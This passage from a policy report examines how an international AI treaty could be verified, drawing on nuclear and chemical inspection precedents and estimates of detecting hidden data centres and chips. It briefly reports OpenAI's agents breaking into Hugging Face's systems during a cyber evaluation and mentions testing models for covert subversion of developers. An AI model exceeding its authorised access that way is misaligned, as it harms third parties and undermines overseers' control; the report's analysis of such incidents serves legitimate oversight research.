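The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has a different design. Its network of 337 facilities uses seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound sensors to detect explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles. The network runs continuously and sends its data to member states, so a small country gets the same seismic data as a large one. The treaty has never entered into force, so the organisation can't yet order an on-site inspection. If it did, 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive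 Council would have to approve each inspection, and the inspectors would come from a roster of trained experts rather than a large permanent staff.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to combine the OPCW's institutions with the CTBTO's continuous monitoring. Their proposed AI agency would monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The comparison with nuclear testing is weaker than it seems because a training run produces nothing like the seismic waves that an underground explosion sends into other countries whether or not the host cooperates. The AI network would therefore depend heavily on data that the inspected state or its companies supplied.

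### The nearest existing practice

The European Commission probably has the strongest legal power to examine frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents don't establish compliance or when it suspects a large-scale risk. It can demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

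This is closer to a treaty inspector's authority than anything else in AI. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and it largely does not cover models that developers never offer in Europe. The Commission also answers to the EU, so in a dispute between the EU and the United States, Washington would treat the Commission's findings as one party's assessment.

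Elsewhere, access depends on the developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and several private testers, and had given outside assessors early access to its o3 model. Government institutes have also tested models together through an international network that began with ten members, not including China. Their first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, so it gave them practice in agreeing on methods but not in gaining access. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a plan under which a company could take a test once and share the results with the network "if desired". Because sharing would be voluntary, a treaty could not rely on it.

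Developers went further in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun this work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these without revealing what was removed.

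Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. Excluding the architecture would matter under a compute treaty, because it includes the number of parameters, which is needed to estimate training compute. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, noted that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already ran a joint business group with it.

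OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, cover the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models might covertly subvert their developers' intentions. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. As a sensible safeguard, Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

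In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That kind of checking would be a treaty inspector's job.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI and published their findings in August. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing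 important details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are trying to do when they work together.

They could therefore reconstruct much of what happened, but they could not read all the evidence themselves. OpenAI had also acknowledged the incident and wanted to explain it, whereas B's developer would be trying to hide the run, and six days would be a short time to search for it.

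### How much assurance an inspection gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such checks. At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an examination of the whole organisation. At levels 3 and 4 auditors take progressively less for granted, and at level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

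METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks like a move towards level 2. OpenAI's pilots are narrower and probably belong nearer level 1. A treaty between rivals would need something close to level 4, because B might be lying. The gap between current arrangements and level 4 is the biggest weakness in the case for inspection today. Company audits can work at lower levels partly because the company has invited the auditors and wants customers to trust it, whereas a state that has secretly broken a treaty wants the inspectors to fail.

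### Pay, speed and dual use

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced staff. An AI agency would need some top engineers to test models and read training code, though not to count chips or install cameras. A hundred of them at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, roughly what the sponsor of the House bill thinks CAISI should receive. A group of governments could afford that. For comparison, METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It may be harder to persuade member states to pay an inspector several times what their own ministers earn. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move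 between companies and auditors, which would protect independence but make recruitment even harder.

The second objection is that AI changes too fast for treaty procedures. Negotiators could write the obligations into the treaty and let a technical committee revise the tests, if they accept that this gives the committee real power over what counts as a violation. Some procedures would also stay useful longer than others. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way for years, while a cyber test might need replacing within months. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An agency could do the same, so a clean report on B's model would lapse when B retrained it. Inspectors would then have to stay on site, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, or return often rather than once a year.

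Dual use, the overlap between civilian and military uses, is harder. If the treaty sets measurable limits, such as a number of operations or a test score, inspectors can report whether B has exceeded them without judging B's intentions. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that confirming compliance with a technical limit does not establish that the limit addresses the danger. The IAEA has a partial answer for uranium, since enrichment is measurable and weapons generally need far higher enrichment than power reactors do. Nobody has found a comparable measurement for an AI model. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help an army break into them, and its test score may be the same in both cases.

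## The case for combining the two, and the case that neither suffices

Inspectors may never reach a building that B has not declared. Intelligence agencies might find it, but they can't see what its chips are doing. The obvious answer is to use both, so that the agencies would tell the inspectors where to look and the inspectors would establish what was there.

The IAEA has combined intelligence with inspection in North Korea and Iran. It found signs of undeclared nuclear work in both countries, but later lost much of its access to them. Some people think that even this combination could not establish what an AI model can do, so states should agree on something easier to check.

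### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full IAEA inspections until 1992. That May it gave the agency a declaration of its nuclear material. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the country showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. North Korea said it had separated this from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

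The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from processing it. The mix of isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and when chemists processed it, so the two should have matched. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match", in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown anyone. The samples also suggested that it had processed fuel several times rather than once, but the inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

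The missing waste was worth looking for because it is bulky. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Five kilograms, roughly enough for one warhead, would leave about 1,000 cubic metres.

In September 1992, two IAEA officials visited two suspected waste sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. They dismissed one as non-nuclear and saw a one-storey building that held military equipment at the other. Satellite photographs, which Fischer says came from the United States, later showed that the building had a lower floor that landscaping had hidden. Photographs from that autumn also showed North Korea covering another likely waste site with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees.

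On 9 February 1993, Blix asked for a special inspection, which the agency can request when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it also objected that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

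In a closed session later that month, the agency's experts showed the photographs to its Board of Governors, which represents member states. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, this was the first such presentation in the agency's history. The photographs showed the waste site before and after it was covered with earth and trees. They were enough to persuade the Board, which backed the request without a vote.

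On 12 March, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. Its statement accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and said an inspection would legitimise American espionage. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. Refusing access was itself a breach, so the Board did not have to decide whether North Korea was building a bomb.

The combination produced good evidence. Even if the United States had faked every photograph, the inspectors' own samples would have contradicted the declaration. But it did not get the inspectors into the two sites. The Security Council only invited North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. A 1994 deal between Washington and Pyongyang froze the nuclear programme but delayed the visits for at least five years. American officials visited a different suspected site in 1999,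 but in December 2002 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. The agency had had no access anywhere in North Korea since April 2009, according to a 2022 IAEA report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

Fischer thought the photographs had set a useful precedent for sharing national intelligence with the agency. He also thought the special inspection procedure had proved very confrontational.

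### Iran's undeclared sites

In January 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive about Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel gave the IAEA material from it. Iran called the documents forgeries, which was easy to claim because they came from its main enemy. The agency could check the documents without relying on Israel's word, by visiting the places they identified and taking samples.

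In February 2019, inspectors took swabs at Turquzabad, a warehouse site that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had publicly named the previous September. They found particles of processed uranium, though Iran had declared no nuclear material there. In 2020, Iran kept inspectors out of two more sites, Varamin and Marivan, for several months. It let them in after the Board called on it to cooperate, and the swabs from both sites also contained processed uranium. At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had demolished the buildings and cleared the ground years earlier, so the agency saw no point in sampling.

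In May 2025, the agency concluded that Iran had run an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium at Varamin between 1999 and 2003, and had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Iran suggested that saboteurs had planted the particles. The samples were strong evidence that Iran had used nuclear material without declaring it, mostly two decades earlier, but not that it was building a weapon in 2025.

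On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), with 11 abstentions. As with North Korea, the breach was a failure to cooperate, this time in explaining the undeclared material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel justified its attack with its own assessment that Iran was close to a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

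Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. At the end of 2025, the agency could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors had shown where Iran once handled uranium, but after the strikes they knew much less about where its uranium was.

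Both investigations relied on evidence that is hard to destroy. At Varamin, uranium particles remained about 17 years after the work had stopped. A training run leaves no evidence that durable. B could copy the finished model to another site and erase its logs, and inspectors who arrived a month later might find only ordinary racks of chips. AI inspectors would therefore have to arrive much sooner than the IAEA did in either country.

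### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host can insist on managed access, but it must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

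By the end of 2025, more than 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, even though members had often accused one another of violations. The United States, for example, has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme.

An accuser has several reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it knew about the site. The host has several days to empty a laboratory, and if inspectors then find nothing, a guilty state looks innocent. The accused state may demand an inspection in return. Each year without a request makes the first one a bigger diplomatic event. Supporters argue that the right to request an inspection may deter cheating even if nobody uses it. That could be true, but there would also be no requests if states were cheating and assumed that nobody would dare to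 make one.

### A draft AI agreement that uses both

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty that combines intelligence gathering with challenge inspections. They work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and their limits are correspondingly strict. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in the invented treaty. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

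A technical body would collect the declarations and coordinate the monitoring. It would also take reports from whistleblowers, and one of its divisions would receive intelligence from any member government. An Executive Council would supervise the body, with the United States and China as its only members at first.

Suppose Japanese intelligence found signs of an undeclared cluster in another member state. Japan would raise its concern with that state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If Japan was still unsatisfied, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. If both the United States and China agreed, the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Japan and the accused state would both have to approve the inspectors, and no state would face more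 than 20 of these inspections a year.

This is much faster than the chemical procedure, but under the draft any Council member can block an inspection, whereas a chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American data centre, and China could block one of a Chinese data centre. Since the Council acts by consensus, each could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

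The rules on information cause a further problem. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If Japan told the body about a secret data centre in China, the body would have to tell China. That would warn China before any inspector arrived and might help it identify the source. The draft also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it does not specify which rule takes precedence if the two conflict. Japan would therefore probably keep its best intelligence to itself or share it only with the United States.

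Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on verifying compliance for themselves, and argue that a small Council can change the rules quickly as AI develops. They are probably right that neither country would join on weaker terms. The draft could work well against a third country that both wanted to inspect. In a dispute between the two, each would have to rely on its own assessment, but access to the other's chip registers and monitoring data would make it much better informed than it is today. Other governments would see the sensitive evidence only if the Council chose to share it.

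### The case against limiting capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They propose limiting computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. On this point they agree with the sceptics, who would leave capability out of a treaty altogether.

Once a model exists, testers can measure some of its abilities, subject to the elicitation problems described earlier. But those abilities can change after the test. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that reasoning models, which can spend more computing on each question, may gain new abilities without another training run. A model that scored below a threshold in March could score above it in June because its owner gave it better tools or more computing.

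A fixed line would also become outdated quickly. The agreed test might not measure the most worrying new ability, and states would have to negotiate each revision of the line, with the state that had the better models having the most to lose.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board supports the sceptics less than it may appear to, because its experts' widely differing estimates concern verification built into computing hardware, not tests of what a model can do. It also describes how rivals could run a test without trusting each other much. Both sides would review the testing code. One would supply its secret model and the other its secret questions, and a trusted execution environment, the sealed-off part of a chip described earlier, would release only the result. The Board, too, doubts that such hardware could withstand every attack by a state.

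Computing is easier to check, but a limit on it becomes weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. They propose banning research that makes training more efficient, and checking compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and records of where researchers work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, so such checks are conceivable. But they are far more intrusive than testing a model, and finding out what researchers are thinking about may be no easier than finding out what a model can do.

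Daley proposes a more modest bargain. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint technical body monitor it, but neither would have to stop. This is close to the first rule in the invented treaty, without the second. He calls the monitored quantity a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Each government would be less likely to be taken by surprise or to start an emergency programme because of a rumour.

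Daley admits that this only makes sense if neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that expected to soon gain a permanent advantage would have no reason to warn anyone. Some signs suggest that both governments see a shared danger. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, though, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

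States could ask for even less and agree only to report incidents, as the planned US-China channel would. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The victim of such an incident has much of the evidence on its own computers and does not need to enter anyone's data centre, but it may still struggle to establish who was responsible. An agreement on incidents would also not cover a dangerous model that had not yet caused one.

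A warning has a similar weakness. If B declares an enormous training run and carries on with it, A has learned something useful but has no treaty right to make B stop.

### Whether an imperfect check can deter

Supporters of verification usually reply to the sceptics that it can deter cheating without catching every violation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists deterring deliberate violations among the functions of verification, along with detecting them and building confidence.

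How likely detection has to be depends on what cheating is worth. Suppose B would gain G from a secret model and lose L through sanctions and other penalties if caught. If A catches B early enough to stop the project, B gets nothing but the penalty. Cheating then pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L,

where p is the chance of being caught. B is therefore deterred when p is greater than G / (G + L). If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough. If the penalty is only half the gain, A needs a chance of about 67%.

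Deterring B is much harder if A catches it only after the model is finished. B then keeps the gain and suffers the penalty, so it is deterred only when p × L is greater than G. With a penalty three times the gain, A now needs a 33% chance of detection. With a penalty half the gain, even certain detection would not deter B. Daley likewise writes that a monitoring system that finds a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information rather than a warning.

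So the reply works for ordinary violations but is weaker for the ones people fear most. If leaders believed that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, no realistic sanction would outweigh the gain. Scher and colleagues think a single violation could end in human extinction, and their draft provides for "Protective Actions" as well as sanctions. The calculation also assumes that other governments believe A when it reports a violation by B. If they don't, the penalty shrinks, and B can expect to gain from cheating even with a lower chance of escaping detection.

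Scientists also cannot decide by themselves how much risk of undetected cheating is acceptable. Daley cites the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from seismologists. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the treaty was unverifiable, and ask for inspections they knew the other side would refuse.

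The deterrence argument is stronger for a limit on computing than for one on capability, because a violation can be noticed earlier. If A noticed the 290-day run in the invented dispute after three months, it would still have more than six months to respond before the run ended. Testers could examine unfinished versions of a model during a declared run, but if B kept the run secret, A would probably have no model to test until B had finished training and copied it.

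## Whether hidden AI computing can be found from outside

Country A can respond in time to country B's secret training run only if it finds the data centre. People who favour national assessments expect A's intelligence agencies to find it. Some supporters of inspection doubt that they would, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres. Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify the size of the site, because one with 100,000 chips is hard to hide but agencies could easily miss one with 1,000.

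### How small is too small

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how well outsiders could find data centres of different sizes. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to human survival. The table gives their reasoning for sites that nobody is trying to hide, with sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Access A needs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
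|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Cooling towers or large chillers stand out on a small building | Chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| Aircraft and drones | B's airspace | The same signs in more detail | The same | The same |
| Electricity records | Help from B's utilities | 10 MW, like several hundred other data centres and many factories | 1 MW, like a large hospital | 0.1 MW, like millions of businesses |
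| Documents and informants | Varies | Many people and records | Fewer | Fewest |
| Overall | | Mostly detectable | Much harder | Nothing distinctive outside |

The satellite estimate depends partly on the economics of cooling. Tall cooling towers are worth buying only for loads above about 5 to 10 MW. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs them but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. It would look unusual in satellite images because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

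The other basis is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest it missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cut-off could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single open analysis.

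Other methods are of limited help. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays flat day and night, unlike an office's, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have flat loads too. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. B could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, about what 100,000 chips need. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Intercepting a data centre's outside traffic may reveal little, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

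Finding a site gets harder if B is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They say they have not studied concealment closely. The cooling-tower clue, at least, looks easy to defeat. B could put its 10,000 chips in a building ten times larger than necessary, where a cooling tower would not stand out, because 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one.

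Hiding a data centre also creates new evidence, though. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites would struggle to find it, but B might have to order it from one of the few companies that have built one. An underground site would cost more and involve more people who could talk. Large AI projects already involve many people. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, not counting builders and suppliers. The chance of a leak may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

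These are estimates of what researchers can do with public information. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, plus intercepts and informants, and they don't publish how small a site they can find. IFP's call for American agencies to monitor foreign computing suggests it thinks they still need to improve. The smallest site they can find could be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents, but C can't check this when deciding whether to believe A.

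### Measuring a known site and finding an unknown one

The best public measurements come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose *Data Centers* database covers 96 large sites. Its *Methodology* explains how analysts estimate what is inside them. They count the cooling units in a satellite image, measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. They use this to estimate how much power the computers draw, then estimate the number of chips from what the owner was buying at the time.

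Estimates based on visible cooling equipment can be very accurate. At Google's data centre in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. Where Epoch AI had another reference figure, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, it had tuned its model using the same reference figures, so the method is probably less accurate than that range suggests. A further analysis found that a power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure about 80% of the time, and product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two.

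A factor of 1.4 is a large uncertainty for a treaty. If A estimated that B's site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, the real number could easily be from 71,000 to 140,000. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 405 days with the smaller number and 207 with the larger, so A could not be sure that B could finish one within a year.

Analysts can also misread what they see. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for part of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Depending on the chip generation, that may exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents, the scale at which satellite detection is supposed to work well. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

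The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, examined two known sites. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of one, a planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. The builder, Khazna, said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so even this simple check depended on how a term was defined.

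Epoch AI's cooling method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. FAS got closer by looking at the substations. It knew that one would supply about 150 MW and inferred that another of similar size would supply about the same. The local utility's plans matched this estimate. The two groups' work is not fully independent, because FAS's analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

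Colossus also provides a small example of a violation caught from the air. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where, according to FAS, xAI had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. But the people who paid for the flight already knew where to look and how many turbines to expect.

FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding a site without that knowledge, since even a very large data centre may look like any other big building. Epoch AI mostly finds sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases. For example, *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Analysts then searched images of Madison County and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana. B would not announce a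 secret site or publish its permits, and it might not reuse a familiar design.

False alarms make the search even harder. Suppose A's software scans a million buildings in B, one of which hides the training run, and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. A would have to rule out about a thousand ordinary buildings. If A used the software to check one building it already suspected, the same error rate would hardly matter.

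Public coverage of AI data centers has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that its database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and started with the United States, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. The chance of finding a given secret site could be much lower than 46% if a state were hiding it.

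### Counting chips instead of buildings

A could also add up the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those whose owners it knows. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had gone to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group, and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them known. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these and leave around a million unaccounted for. They don't show a calculation for this estimate, so it is best read as an informed guess.

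These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, and that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power. Both figures are consistent with a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

A limit of a million chips would not reassure A much. If B gathered all of them in one place, it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. B would be very unlikely to get them all, but it would need only a tenth of them for the slower run in the invented dispute.

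The limit isn't firm either, because Epoch AI infers ownership from chipmakers' revenue, analysts' estimates and capital spending rather than from serial numbers. For Google's TPUs alone, its confidence interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about one well-known owner is larger than the million supposedly unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track location.

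Smuggling adds to the problem. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, but it cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into the country in 2024. Some were the older, slower A100, but the total is close to the number of chips in the invented run. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine American export controls.

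A treaty could make the count much better. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, with international inspectors checking samples. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through channels that left records. This is plausible for a country that imports its chips, but less so for one that makes them, because the state that A suspected would control the manufacturer's records. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's leading source of AI computing power.

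Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips made after a treaty starts. Only three companies make the fast memory that these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, A would only have to search for chips that B had hidden before the treaty began. But the stock of pre-treaty chips grows every year that governments wait. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates, Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

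### The same capability from fewer chips

The run in the invented dispute can serve as a baseline. At 40% efficiency, each of B's 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^27 FLOP takes about 289 days. Excluding cooling, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1.2 kW, so the whole run draws about 120 MW. The power per chip matches Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW.

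Then suppose better training methods cut the computing needed for the same capability ninefold, which would take two years at the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite. B could then train an equally capable model with 10,000 chips in about 321 days. The last row of the table adds a second ninefold improvement.

| Computing needed | Chips | Days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 289 | 120 MW |
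| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 321 | 12 MW |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 357 | 1.2 MW |

On these assumptions, after four years B could train the model at a site that used about as much electricity as a large hospital. The table probably overstates the power needed, because chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt. After two years, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need less than 5 MW rather than 12, which would make the site smaller than those the public evidence shows satellites can find. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha also implies lower power use per H100-equivalent, with 904,000 of them on 395 MW by late 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each.

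Developers can also spread training over several smaller sites. This makes the size of any one building less informative, but B would still have to get the chips from somewhere.

The rate of improvement is uncertain, and a secret project with few chips might not keep up with the best methods. Still, only a long halt in AI research would stop the trend, and the treaty's first rule does not account for the trend. That rule covers only runs above 10^27 FLOP, so B could carry out the 10,000-chip run without declaring it and still comply. A might measure B's computing perfectly and still miss a model as capable as the one the limit was meant to catch.

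A and B could keep lowering the limit, but A would then have to find ever smaller sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts much lower, at 10^24 FLOP. On the assumptions above, 100 chips could exceed that in 289 days, and they would fit in the 12-metre container. Satellites are unlikely to find them, so enforcing a limit that low would have to rely on chip tracking and informants.

A limit on computing is still easier to check from outside than a limit on capability. If A finds a 120 MW site, it can estimate how many chips are inside and roughly how much computing they could do in a year, but no photograph or power reading can show what the resulting model can do. Measuring computing becomes less useful each year, however. Baker and colleagues expect the same trend to affect even sensors placed inside declared data centres. They think these sensors would be most useful early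 in a treaty's life, and would stay useful for longer if societies get better at withstanding the harm that AI can do.

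## Whether testers with the model in hand agree on what it can do

A government that accused a rival of crossing a capability limit would need test results, and other governments would want to know whether a second tester would get the same results. Open-weight models are the best way to check this because anyone can download and run the same files. In 2026, several organisations tested leading Chinese open-weight models and published their findings.

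### Four estimates of one gap

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Testers usually describe such a model by how many months it trails the best American ones. They find an earlier American model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases.

CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, which made V4 Pro roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. It contrasted this with DeepSeek's own test scores, which suggested that V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, models then about two months old.

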